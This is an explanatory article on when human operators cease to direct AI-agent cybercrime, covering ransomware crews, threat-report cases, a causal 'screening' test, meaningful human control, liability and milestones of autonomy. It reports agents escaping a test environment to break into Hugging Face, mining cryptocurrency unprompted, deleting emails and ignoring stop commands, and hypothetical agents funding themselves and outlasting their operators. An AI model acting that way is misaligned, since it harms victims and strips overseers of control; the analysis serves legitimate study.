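# Forecasts of when human operators stop directing AI-driven crime

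## How AI agents entered criminal hacking

Criminal hackers break into other people's computers for money. Until recently people did nearly all of the work, but since 2025 criminals have handed a growing part of it to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that takes many steps towards a goal without a prompt for each step. Threat analysts, forecasters and AI evaluators now try to predict when hacking campaigns will run without human choices. The operator is the person who sets up the agent and gives it its goal. An operator may still want the crime and collect the money after their choices no longer determine whom the agent attacks or what it does. Judging whether that has happened requires knowing what operators used to decide.

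### The stages of an intrusion

Many intrusions for profit end with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. Others end with the attackers stealing data and threatening to publish it, and some groups do both. These attacks have roughly six stages, and traditionally a person had to make decisions at each one.

| Stage | What happens | What a person traditionally chose |
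|---|---|---|
| Finding a victim | Criminals scan the internet for vulnerable machines or buy stolen passwords in bulk | Which openings lead to a business that might pay |
| Getting in | The intruder uses a password or exploits a software flaw | Which way in to use, and whether to keep a spare |
| Spreading | The intruder moves from the first machine through the network, often with administrators' own tools | Where to go next, and how much noise to risk |
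| Stealing or destroying | The intruder copies data out, deletes backups or encrypts files | Whether to encrypt, steal or do both, and which data would hurt most |
| Demanding money | The victim receives a demand and a deadline | The price, the threat and when to settle |
| Cashing out | Criminals split the cryptocurrency payment across exchanges and convert it | Whom to trust with the money, and how to share it |

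People chose the victims, but usually from a list that a scan or a bulk purchase had already produced. According to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, criminals gain most of their initial access opportunistically and sort through it afterwards, because few victims ever pay. Brokers do much of the sorting. They buy stolen passwords, most of which cost under $100, test them, estimate the size of the network behind each one, look up the company's value in business registers, and resell the promising ones for thousands of dollars.

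Later choices took more judgement. The NCSC describes crews that encrypt the files of logistics companies and manufacturers, which cannot work without them, but steal data without encrypting it from healthcare providers and law firms, where privacy matters more. Some crews also claim to spare hospitals and critical infrastructure on moral grounds. The NCSC discounts this because a criminal who attacks a supplier cannot know who depends on it. Human-run crime therefore already caused harm that nobody had chosen.

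### Who does what in a ransomware crew

Few crews do all of this themselves. *Ransomware groups business structure*, a chart by the EU police agency Europol, shows a core group with senior managers and back-end developers; a second tier with testers, system administrators, recruiters, legal teams and ransom negotiators; and outside services that sell access, hosting and money laundering.

The most common arrangement is ransomware as a service. Developers write the software and run a web portal, often with a negotiation channel and a site for publishing stolen data. Affiliates obtain access, carry out the attack and keep most of the ransom. The developers' cut used to be about 45 per cent, and the NCSC reports that competition has pushed it down. Negotiators talk to the victim. *Inside the world of ransomware*, based on the security firm Northwave's conversations with ransomware actors, reports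 that negotiators often did not know which company they were negotiating with and mostly had no idea how the crew had got in. Launderers, whom the university research project Emphasis calls "monetisers" in *Inside a ransomware attack*, turn the cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

This arrangement divides knowledge and decisions among several people. When ransomware struck Royal Mail, LockBit, the group behind the software, denied responsibility until it worked out which of its affiliates had done it. The DarkSide brand collapsed after an affiliate attacked the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US east coast, and law enforcement seized that affiliate's cryptocurrency. The developers of such a service intend extortion in general, but someone else usually picks the victim. An operator who hands the work to AI agents is in roughly the same position as LockBit's developers, except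 that there may be no affiliate with motives of their own whom the police can arrest and question.

### What an agent is, and how it gets its goal

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call a harness or scaffolding, turns the text into action. The harness passes the goal to the model, which returns a plan and a request to use a tool, such as a network scanner. The harness runs the tool and feeds the result back, and the model returns its next request. The loop repeats until the goal is met, the money runs out or somebody stops it. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, list the usual parts of an agent as a model, short-term and long-term memory, a way to look things up, and tools that reach outside systems. In larger set-ups, a coordinating agent divides the job among specialised agents that share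 a memory.

The same survey grades autonomy from Level 0, where a fixed input gives a fixed output, to Level 4, where a system plans, acts and learns continuously and auditors struggle to follow it. The scale leaves out the person using the system. This matters because a harness can stop for a person's approval at every step or at none, regardless of what its model can do.

Operators give the agent a goal in ordinary language, sometimes in one prompt but more often in a prompt plus files that the agent reads at the start of each session. These files contain instructions, notes on what worked before and a list of permitted targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report by the company that makes the Claude models, describes groups that saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions so that the next session could continue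 the campaign. It also describes operators who set a general goal, such as accessing whatever a stolen password would open, and left the model to examine the network, write the scripts and keep trying.

Agents need a model to run on, and criminals often steal access to one. They take the keys or session tokens that paying customers use to reach an AI service, then use them or resell the access through underground proxy services. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* calls this "LLMjacking". Thieves who use a stolen key run the model at the customer's expense and, as Anthropic points out, hide their identity, because the activity appears under the customer's name.

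### From drafting to coordinating

In early 2025, AI mostly helped people who did the hacking themselves. Google's *AI risk and resilience* reports that state-backed groups from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran used models to fix code, research weaknesses and draft phishing messages, largely without getting past the models' safety guardrails or achieving anything new. By August, a model was carrying out parts of an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes an extortionist who targeted at least 17 organisations and let Claude choose which data to steal and how much to demand.

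Over the following winter, Google described more limited uses of AI. The November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a regular report by the Google Threat Intelligence Group, reported that attackers had begun to use malware that alters its own behaviour with a model's help. The February edition (2026) showed attackers using models for separate stages of their attacks. An Iranian group gave Gemini, Google's model, a target's biography and had it devise a persona the target might respond to. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used it to map job roles and salaries at defence companies. One malware family sent Gemini a request and received the source code for its own next stage, so the model did one job in an attack that somebody else had designed. Google also found a tool advertised as offering autonomous agents, but no evidence that anyone was using such capabilities.

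That last finding seems at odds with Anthropic's account, published three months earlier, of GTG-1002, a suspected state-sponsored campaign of autonomous attacks. Both companies were probably right, since each sees its own model most clearly.

By May the two accounts were closer. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) called the model "an active participant in the offensive chain". Its main example was a group with suspected links to China that ran two open-source agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One framework kept a running memory of the targets' exposed systems and switched between scanning tools based on its interim results, while the other used several agents to find and check weaknesses. The frameworks coordinated several steps, but all of them came early in the intrusion. Google also examined an Android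 program that sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini and taps or swipes as the reply directs. A separate part of the program supplies the goal, so a person could still be setting it.

In an autumn report, Anthropic found that in a majority of the hacking operations it described, AI had carried out attack steps directly or coordinated them, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In September Google still had "not yet observed" attackers running fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, as Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported. Ten weeks later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for November reported that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". According to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, Google had for the first time identified attackers who automated both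 the discovery of software weaknesses and their exploitation, with no human involved. That claim covers breaking into a system, but not later steps such as demanding a ransom.

### Who produces the evidence

Almost everything known about these crimes comes from threat reports, in which companies and agencies describe malicious activity they have observed. AI developers' reports are the best evidence of how much a person directed, because a developer can examine both what the user typed and what the agent then did, as Anthropic can with Claude. But a developer learns little about work done on a rival's model, or on an open-weight model, whose public parameters let anyone run it without the developer's monitoring. The published cases are also not a representative sample. Anthropic states that it chose the most notable and novel ones and that they are not typical misuse.

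Security vendors investigate the same events after a break-in, using logs, leftover code and the attackers' own servers. Google both runs an AI model, Gemini, and owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates intrusions. Much of what investigators say about AI's role is inference. In the May tracker, Google concluded with high confidence that a model had helped criminals build one exploit, because the script contained textbook-style explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Google did not think the model was Gemini. Such marks can show that a model wrote the code, but not who chose the victim. Attackers occasionally leave an agent's instruction files on an open server, as in one case that Help Net Security relays, and investigators can then read some of the instructions directly.

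Governments hear from victims and can seize servers and money. *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reported that the FBI issued an alert on 13 November 2026 that criminals had been using ARTEX, an open-source agent framework, since at least August against finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. But officials also depend on others for information. The NCSC took its count of British ransomware victims from Secureworks, a security company. Secureworks had counted names on the criminals' leak sites, which do not list victims who paid. The NCSC adds that the division of labour among criminals often makes it impossible to attribute an incident to a single group.

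Vendors also sell protection against what they describe. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), the company's announcement of the November findings, promoted a product called Google AI Threat Defense in the same sentence as the news that attackers were shifting to autonomous attacks. This is a reason to read the details before the headline, but hardly a reason to dismiss the findings, since a pure sales pitch would have left out Google's September admission that it had seen no fully autonomous pipeline. Newspapers can exaggerate further. ETV Bharat's headline described attacks "With No Human Involvement", but the article described one process, turning a new software patch into a working attack, that had needed no human in at least one case.

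### Misuse, misalignment and the question between them

Most people would call all of this misuse, meaning harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause. The extortionist of August 2025 is a clear example. In misalignment, by contrast, an AI system pursues aims, or accepts harms, that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Khaama Press reports that in July 2026, experimental agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and used exposed credentials and software flaws to get into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. No criminal had asked them to do this. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, which rejects his allegations.

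People who worry about misalignment often talk about warning shots, harmful but survivable events that make others take a larger danger seriously and act on it. Whether an event works as a warning depends partly on how people explain it, and people can easily explain a ransomware attack by saying that criminals wanted money.

Suppose, though, that an operator tells an agent to extort money from whomever it can and goes to bed. The agent breaks into a software supplier, reaches a hospital through it and wipes the hospital's backups. The operator's greed explains why there was a crime, but it does less to explain why the victim was this hospital. It barely explains the wiped backups if a different agent with the same instructions would have left them alone. At what point does the operator's motive stop explaining the harm?

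The operators in Anthropic's September cases had handed over some of the direction to AI. The company wrote that one group very often may not have understood the networks its agents were working in, and left the specifics to the model. Across its cases, people were still closely involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and turning them into money.

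## What it means for a human operator to direct an AI-run crime

In the hospital example, the operator wanted to commit extortion and the agent found the hospital. Whether the operator directed that attack depends on whether a person intervened while it ran and how much that person had decided before it started. Reports often merge these two questions. ETV Bharat's headline about attacks "With No Human Involvement" suggests that nobody intervened, but somebody could still have chosen the victims beforehand.

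### Choices made before the attack and during it

Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, offer a scale that measures how much of the decision-making a person fixes when launching a system and how much the system generates afterwards. They write about civilian hackers in wartime, but the scale works for criminals too. The last column below translates their military examples into crime.

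| Level | What the operator fixes | What the system chooses | A criminal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and steps | Nothing | Run this script against this company at midnight |
| 2 | Target and type of method | The particular technique | Enter this company through its remote-access service |
| 3 | Target | The method | Get into this company by any route |
| 4 | A class of targets | Targets within the class, and methods | Extort dental practices in one country |
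| 5 | An objective | Targets, methods and execution | Make money by extortion |

Approval during the attack is a separate matter, since a person can give or skip it at any of the five levels.

A person can direct all of an attack that runs completely automatically. A worm, for example, is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Nobody intervenes once its author releases it, and it may reach machines the author has never heard of, but the author wrote the rules for where it spreads and what it does on arrival. Saito and colleagues compare a worm to a landmine, because the person who buries a landmine does not know who will step on it but has already decided that whoever does will be the victim.

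A crew that approves each step can direct an attack while deciding almost nothing in advance. It points an agent at a company, reads each proposal and approves or rejects it. The agent may suggest steps that nobody in the crew would have thought of, but it takes none of them without a person's approval.

Suppose a criminal gives an agent a batch of stolen passwords, tells it only to make money and goes away. This is level 5 with no approval, and the criminal provides little direction of either kind.

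In the last example, nobody asked for a crime. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) cites an agent of the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during its training. Alibaba's researchers wrote that no prompt had requested the mining and that the task did not require it. Krook also imagines a user who tells an agent "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find it running an illegal pyramid scheme.

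Krook's user and the criminal with the stolen passwords gave almost the same instruction, and neither intervened. They wanted different things, but neither axis measures intent. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, uses intent to sort the crimes that groups of interacting agents might commit. Some systems faithfully carry out criminal aims that people built into them, so responsibility traces back to those people, while others produce crimes that nobody planned, and responsibility becomes diffuse. The money-making criminal's case fits neither category well, because a person wanted a crime but the agent may choose victims and do damage that the person never considered.

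Saito and colleagues assign level 5, on a five-level scale, to a hacktivist who picks the organisation to attack and leaves every later choice to the agent. That person directs very little beyond the choice of victim, so it is more useful to ask separately about victims, methods and limits (things the agent must not do) than to assign a single level.

An operator's limits can also stop working during a run. Saito and colleagues report that in February 2026 a user told an agent built on the OpenClaw framework to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act on its own. The agent lost that restriction when its software condensed the conversation to save space, and it started deleting emails. Repeated stop commands failed, and the user had to physically end the process. Evidence of human direction should therefore show what governed the agent when it acted, which may differ from the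 instructions typed at the start.

### Screening

The hospital example raised a further question: would a different agent with the same instructions have left the backups alone? An idea from the philosophy of probability makes it precise. Hans Reichenbach, in a book published in 1956 after his death, asked how to tell real causes from mere correlations. When the mercury in a barometer falls, a storm often follows, but the barometer does not cause the storm. A drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Once you know that the pressure has dropped, the barometer reading tells you nothing more about the chance of a storm. Reichenbach called this "screening off". In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), C screens A off from E when

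P(E | A & C) = P(E | C).

That is, the probability of E given both A and C equals the probability of E given C alone.

Applying this to crime is a device of this reference, and neither Reichenbach nor the legal writers discussed below should get the blame for it. Let D be the operator's direction, meaning their choices about victims, methods and limits. Let M be the model's own tendencies, such as whether it respects limits that nobody spelled out. Let H be a particular harm. Direction screens the model's tendencies from the harm when

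P(H | D, M) = P(H | D)

for every value that M can take. In words: once you know what the operator chose, learning what kind of model they used does not change how likely the harm was. If you could swap the model for one with different tendencies and keep the operator's choices fixed, the harm would be just as probable.

D has to exclude the operator's choice of model, because otherwise fixing D would also fix M, and the equality would hold trivially. The harm also has to be specific. When an operator names the victim but leaves the methods open, fixing D may mean that the model's tendencies make no difference to who suffered but still affect whether the backups survived.

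Screening can happen in two ways. With the worm, there may be no model running, and so no tendencies to affect the outcome. With the crew that approves each step, the model's tendencies can affect the harm only through what a person agrees to. This second structure is a chain, which Reichenbach recognised along with the common cause in the barometer example. In the encyclopedia's example of a chain, how people with HIV caught it makes no difference to whether they develop AIDS.

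### A worked example

Suppose an agent attacks the system of a bystander whom the operator had no wish to harm, and that 10% of the models criminals use ignore unstated limits while 90% stay within them. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a human approves each target, and the chance of hitting a bystander is 2% whether the model respects limits or ignores them, because the human's own mistakes cause these incidents. Out of 1,000 such campaigns, 100 use models that ignore limits and cause 2 incidents, while 900 use models that respect limits and cause 18. Models that ignore limits are therefore involved in 2 of the 20 incidents, or 10%, which is the same as their share of the campaigns. This means an incident is not evidence of which kind of model was used.

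Suppose that when the agent has only a broad goal, the chance of an incident stays at 2% for a model that respects limits but rises to 30% for one that ignores them. The 900 campaigns using models that respect limits still produce 18 incidents, but the 100 using models that ignore them now produce 30. Models that ignore limits are therefore involved in 30 of the 48 incidents, or 62.5%. An incident now gives strong reason to suspect the model, because the operator's choices no longer account for it.

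A careless approver falls in between. Suppose the approver properly checks half the targets and approves the rest without checking. If the model ignores limits, the chance of an incident is the average of 2% and 30%, or 16%. The 100 campaigns produce 16 incidents and the other 900 produce 18, so the probability that the model ignores limits rises to 47%.

| Who decides on targets | Chance of incident, model respects limits | Chance of incident, model ignores limits | Probability after an incident that the model ignores limits |
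|---|---|---|---|
| A human approves each one | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| A human checks nine in ten | 2% | 4.8% | 21% |
| A human checks half | 2% | 16% | 47% |
| The agent, given a broad goal | 2% | 30% | 62.5% |

Checking half the targets removes much less than half of the suspicion. Even when an approver checks nine in ten targets, the probability is still about twice its starting value. Screening weakens quickly because models that ignore limits cause far more than their share of the attacks that get past it.

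These probabilities describe many campaigns of the same kind and do not settle what happened in any one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates this with a theatre troupe whose two leading actors often fall ill on the same night because they eat at the same restaurants. In that example, tainted food is about 88% likely when both actors are ill. Similarly, a figure of 62.5% leaves more than one chance in three that the model stayed within its limits and something else went wrong.

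Nobody can rerun a real crime with a different model to compare how often each attacks bystanders. Researchers could approximate this by giving several models identical instructions on a simulated network, running each many times and counting the attacks on bystanders. The results would apply only to those instructions, because the test doesn't vary the operator's direction.

### Why approval can fail to screen

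Real approvers are probably closer to the middle rows of the table than to the top one. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes supervisors of automated systems as short of time and information and inclined to accept what the system offers. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that involving a person does not make that person effective when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

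Krook doubts that people could review every decision a network of agents makes, because there are hundreds of them and checking each one would make the work very slow. Reviewing only the important decisions is also hard, because it is often unclear which those are. Sending an email, for example, is routine unless it carries confidential data out of the company. Users also have a reason to stop checking, since supervision costs money. Krook has businesses in mind, but a criminal crew that runs many intrusions at once faces the same cost.

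A diligent approver can fail too, because the agent usually writes the description the approver relies on. If it reports that a hospital's server belongs to the intended victim, the approver may read every word and still approve the wrong attack. Saito and colleagues expect approval to protect less as systems get better at generating and framing the options they present. An agent that keeps proposing bystanders as targets also gives even a good approver more chances to make a mistake. The 2% in both columns of the table's top row assumes an ideal approver, who checks targets against some independent source and does not tire.

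### Meaningful human control

Before criminals had AI agents, philosophers were working on a related problem with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once somebody launches them. Campaigners and many governments wanted these weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control.

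They call one condition *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts of the situation, so that its behaviour would change if either were different. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

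The other condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of responsible choice at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

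Screening matches this account on several points. Under both, a person's presence is not enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop without being in control. Both also allow direction from a distance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander can control a weapon without deciding on each attack as it happens, although they doubt that present training and procedures prepare commanders to do so. Neither idea requires the result to be good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway for an unlawful attack. Although the commander's reasons are wrong, the weapon serves them, so it is under meaningful human control and the commander is culpable. A criminal can have meaningful human control over a crime in the same sense.

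Tracking depends on what the system would have done if the person's reasons had been different, whereas screening depends on what would have happened if the person had made the same choices with a different model. Suppose an operator gives only a broad goal, and the agent guesses correctly that they would not want to attack hospitals. The agent tracks the operator's reasons, because it would have behaved differently if the operator had been visibly more ruthless. But another model given the same instruction might have attacked a hospital, so the operator's direction does not screen the harm. The philosophical account permits this because, according to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, it bases control mainly on how far a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals, and less on the causal link between them.

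They also differ over whose reasons count. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a system can track the reasons of designers, programmers or legislators as well as those of the person using it. An agent that refuses a criminal's order because its developer trained it to refuse could therefore be under meaningful human control, even though the criminal has lost control of it. Screening, as defined above, concerns only the operator.

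Whether operators understand their tools matters to the tracing condition but not to the screening condition. A novice who buys a hacking kit with fixed rules and runs it without understanding it still meets the screening condition, because the rules leave no room for a model's tendencies to affect the outcome. The novice may fail the tracing condition, and we would then have to look to the kit's author for someone who understood what it would do. The group in Anthropic's report that left the specifics to the model may have understood just as little, but in that case the model's tendencies had room to affect the outcome.

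Screening is more practical than tracking for deciding when operators have stopped directing a crime. To apply tracking, people must first agree on which reasons are relevant and whose they are, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people may disagree about this. Screening needs only the operator's instructions, a specific harm and a comparison between models. However, it doesn't address whether anybody was in a position to prevent the harm, so tracing is needed for that question.

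### How much the machine did, and who is liable

Screening also differs from the share of the work that a machine does. The worm does all the work, but its author's direction screens everything. By contrast, a crew that breaks into companies by hand might first show an agent a list of fifty and attack whichever one it picks. The agent would do only a minute's work, but its tendencies would determine the victim. Saito and colleagues make a similar point with an agent built on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, which in a 2024 experiment exploited 87% of a set of known software flaws when given their public descriptions. They argue that if a hacktivist approved each of the agent's steps, the operative decisions would remain human, however much of the technical work the agent did.

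Legal responsibility is separate from direction and can continue after direction ends. Krook, who writes mainly about English law, regards a user who orders an agent to commit a crime as the easy case, because the user acted and intended the crime, even though the agent carried out the last step. The law reached this position long before computers, through cases in which one person used another who did not know about the crime. In Saunders and Archer, a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murdering the child and did not convict the wife.

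The child's death depended on the wife's tendencies as well as the husband's choices. If she had been someone who kept her apples to herself, the child would have lived, but the husband was still guilty. An operator whose agent passes an attack on to a victim the operator never chose may be in much the same position, except that the agent is software, which the law cannot convict even if it "knew" what it was doing.

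Krook thinks a user is not liable if the agent commits an unrelated crime that the user neither intended nor foresaw. The user who asked only for lots of money and got a pyramid scheme did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the agent is not a legal person. Krook calls this a *responsibility gap*, a term from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, and counts 20 combinations of party and scenario, only one of which gives clear liability. The count makes the gap look wider than it is, because five of the 20 combinations involve the AI agent itself, which current law cannot hold liable in any scenario. There is still a gap when the user wanted no crime, but not when the user wanted one, so two people can type nearly the same words, direct the agent equally little and face different legal outcomes.

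An operator can also direct a crime without being held liable. Krook considers a user who hides behind a proxy or a shell company and leaves no chat logs. Even if this user chose every victim by name, the courts cannot reach them, and investigators cannot tell whether the agent followed its orders.

The law of war applies a different test, which leads to a different result. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. To count as direct participation, an act must, among other things, cause harm in one causal step or be an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation that does. Saito and colleagues consider a hacktivist who configures a team of agents to attack a military logistics provider, launches it and walks away. Over the following hours or days, the agents decide which machines to attack, how and when. The harm is therefore many causal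 steps from the launch, and no other human takes part whose conduct the rules could classify. By default, the hacktivist counts as an indirect participant, like people who finance or manufacture weapons.

Saito and colleagues think this result conflicts with the purpose of the rule, since the hacktivist deliberately aimed the system at a military target. Their test determines whether an opposing force may lawfully attack a civilian, which is separate from whether a court may convict one. A hacktivist who keeps civilian protection could still be prosecuted for the intrusion. In criminal law the operator's intention is usually enough to connect them with the harm, while the rule on direct participation depends on the operator's decisions, and in this case the operator made only the first one.

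Both purposes require a record of what the operator fixed at the start, and Saito and colleagues found that existing AI governance tools do not keep one. They propose that cloud platforms log the level at which each customer launches an agent. They concede that this would miss anyone who runs an agent on their own hardware, and that a determined operator could split a broad goal into a series of requests that each look narrow.

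## Milestones that would show the operator has become nominal

A nominal operator is a real person who wanted some crime but whose choices no longer determine what the agent does or to whom. Nobody yet keeps the record that Saito and colleagues propose, so investigators usually have to reconstruct an operator's decisions after the crime. The six milestones below are one way to divide the question of whether an operator is nominal into parts, which are easier to check than whether an attack was "fully autonomous", the single question news reports tend to focus on. The milestones are a synthesis of legal writing, think-tank work and the history of malicious software, and no agency or company uses them as a scale.

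| Milestone | What investigators would observe |
|---|---|
| 1. One intrusion runs from entry to harm with no human input | An agent gets in, spreads, and steals, destroys or demands, and nobody sends it a message in between |
| 2. The agent chooses its own victims | The agent attacks people whom no list, filter or message from a person had picked out |
| 3. The agent chooses the kind of crime, the damage or the demand | With one broad goal, the agent extorts money from one victim and defrauds another, and sets its own price |
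| 4. The operation obtains its own computing power, accounts and money | The proceeds of one crime pay for the servers and model access behind the next, and no person handles the payment |
| 5. The operation continues unchanged when the operator is absent, arrested or objects | New victims and new methods keep appearing after police detain the operator, or after the operator orders a stop |
| 6. A crime occurs that no person wanted | An agent breaks into a system or takes money although nobody who built or used it was after a crime |

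For each of these milestones, there is an ordinary crime that leaves much the same traces. Applying the list mostly means ruling out those crimes, using the agent's instructions, the logs and timing of its actions, and any messages that police seize.

### An intrusion that nobody attends

The best evidence for milestone 1 is a complete log in which a person's message sets the goal and every later entry is a step by the agent. The harness's settings also matter, because they show whether the agent had to stop for a human to approve, refuse or choose the next step. Timing is weaker evidence. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), collects security firms' averages for ordinary intrusions: about 48 minutes to move from the first machine to a second, three days to copy data out and four days to set off ransomware. An agent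 that did all of this in an hour would stand out, but a well-written script could be as fast.

A log can help distinguish an agent from a script. According to a report covered by TechInformed, a technology news site, agents in long attacks run irrelevant commands, lose track of what they have done, and cannot recover from simple errors unless a person steps in. A script also fails when it meets something its author did not plan for. The log entry to look for would therefore be one showing that the agent got past an unexpected problem without human help.

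The log may be incomplete, however. An operator could approve each step in a private chat connected to the harness, and the model's developer might never see it. A mostly unattended campaign also falls short of the milestone. Just Security, a law and policy site, described GTG-1002 as "planned and executed primarily by an AI system". But Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that people stepped in at a few decision points and had to check the model's findings by hand because it invented some of them. The estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work does not show who directed the campaign, since a person may need only five minutes to choose a victim and decide to go ahead.

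### The Morris worm

Suppose the log is complete and nobody intervened. That still shows little about who directed the crime, as a program from 1988 demonstrates.

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm to show how weak the security of computer networks was. On 2 November he released it from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeal court, upheld his conviction, describes the rules he gave the worm. It had four ways of getting into a machine. Before copying itself, it checked whether the machine already held a copy, and went ahead if the answer was "no". Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely answer "yes", so he made the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes".

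Morris had badly underestimated how often each machine would receive the check. Seventy "yes" answers produced ten extra copies, and enough copies brought a machine to a halt. Shutting a computer down killed the worm, and Morris had expected that to happen every week or two, but the copies piled up much faster. Machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was clogged and the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

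The Morris worm scores high if judged by the table alone. It ran from entry to harm with no human input and kept spreading after its author objected. It also resembles a crime that nobody wanted. According to the FBI, a friend of Morris told a reporter that Morris had meant the worm as a harmless experiment and that a programming error had made it spread.

Morris's worm did run unattended, but he had directed everything it did. Anyone who knew his one-in-seven rule and the traffic on the network could have worked out roughly what would happen, so his design determined the harm even though he didn't foresee it.

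The other two resemblances are weaker. Morris sent his objection to programmers, not to the worm, so the worm's persistence shows only how he built it. He also wanted to enter other people's computers, so he intended the crime, even if not its scale. On appeal he argued that the government should have had to prove that he meant to cause damage too. The court disagreed because it read the statute as requiring intent only for the unauthorised access.

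An attack's log may look much the same whether the operator decided everything beforehand or almost nothing, so investigators need the instructions given to the AI to tell which happened.

### Choosing the victim and the crime

Milestone 2 requires that the operator's instructions leave the choice of victim open and that the logs show the agent comparing candidates and picking one. Messages in which the operator learns the victim's name after the attack would be supporting evidence. A list of permitted targets in the agent's files, of the kind Anthropic found, would rule the milestone out. Selection criteria set by the operator would come close to ruling it out. For example, if the operator asks for dental practices with more than fifty staff, an agent that searches a business register for them is mostly applying the operator's rule.

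Milestone 3 needs the same kind of evidence about the crime itself. The instructions would name a broad aim, such as making money, and the logs would show the agent weighing theft against extortion or working out a price. The extortionist of August 2025 let Claude set the demands but had already chosen extortion, so Claude made only part of this choice. If every ransom comes to about the same share of the victim's revenue, the agent may be applying a formula that somebody wrote into its files rather than using its own judgement.

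Ransomware affiliates are a good test of both milestones because they chose victims and carried out attacks for other people long before criminals had AI agents. LockBit's developers had to work out which affiliate had hit Royal Mail, so if not knowing the victim were enough to make an operator nominal, they would already have qualified.

What saves the developers from that label, or at least stops it from meaning very much, is that the choices passed to another person. Let D₁ stand for the developers' choices, D₂ for the affiliate's, H for the harm and M for the tendencies of any AI model that the affiliate uses. Fixing D₁ alone leaves a lot unexplained, since a different affiliate might have left Royal Mail alone. But if the affiliate picks the target and properly reviews what the model does, then

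P(H | D₁, D₂, M) = P(H | D₁, D₂).

Given the choices of both people, D₁ and D₂, the probability of harm does not depend on the model's tendencies, M. If an agent replaces the affiliate, there is no D₂, and the probability of harm becomes P(H | D₁, M). If that probability varies with M, human choices do not fully account for the harm.

Investigators would therefore need evidence about the whole crew, because an operator who has never heard of the victim may have a partner who chose it, or may have bought a shortlist of targets from a broker.

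An agent can also choose a target without its own tendencies affecting the choice. Suppose several different models receive the same stolen passwords and the instruction to make money, and all of them attack the same rich, badly defended company. Nobody named the company, but swapping one model for another would not have changed the target, and a competent operator could have predicted it. Tests on a cyber range, a simulated network for trying out attacks safely, could show how often models agree. They seem unlikely to agree when the instructions are vague. Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight model Kimi K3, warns in its release notes that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company advises people to set explicit limits if they need the agent to stay within boundaries.

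### Supplying itself and outliving its operator

A person usually pays for a criminal operation's servers, registers its accounts and tops up its credit. Even if they have stopped choosing victims, they can still shut the operation down by not paying. Milestone 4 removes that control. IAPS describes how an agent might buy computing power, break into cloud accounts, and steal funds or mine cryptocurrency to cover its costs. It adds that operators have a reason to allow this, because setting up infrastructure themselves makes them easier to trace.

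One milestone would be an agent paying for its own operation with victims' money. The evidence would be payment records tracing that money to hosting bills through wallets that only the agent controlled, along with logs of the agent opening the accounts. An operation would not meet this milestone if criminals gave the agent a stolen key to an AI service, or loaded a wallet with enough money for six months and left, because they would have supplied the resources themselves.

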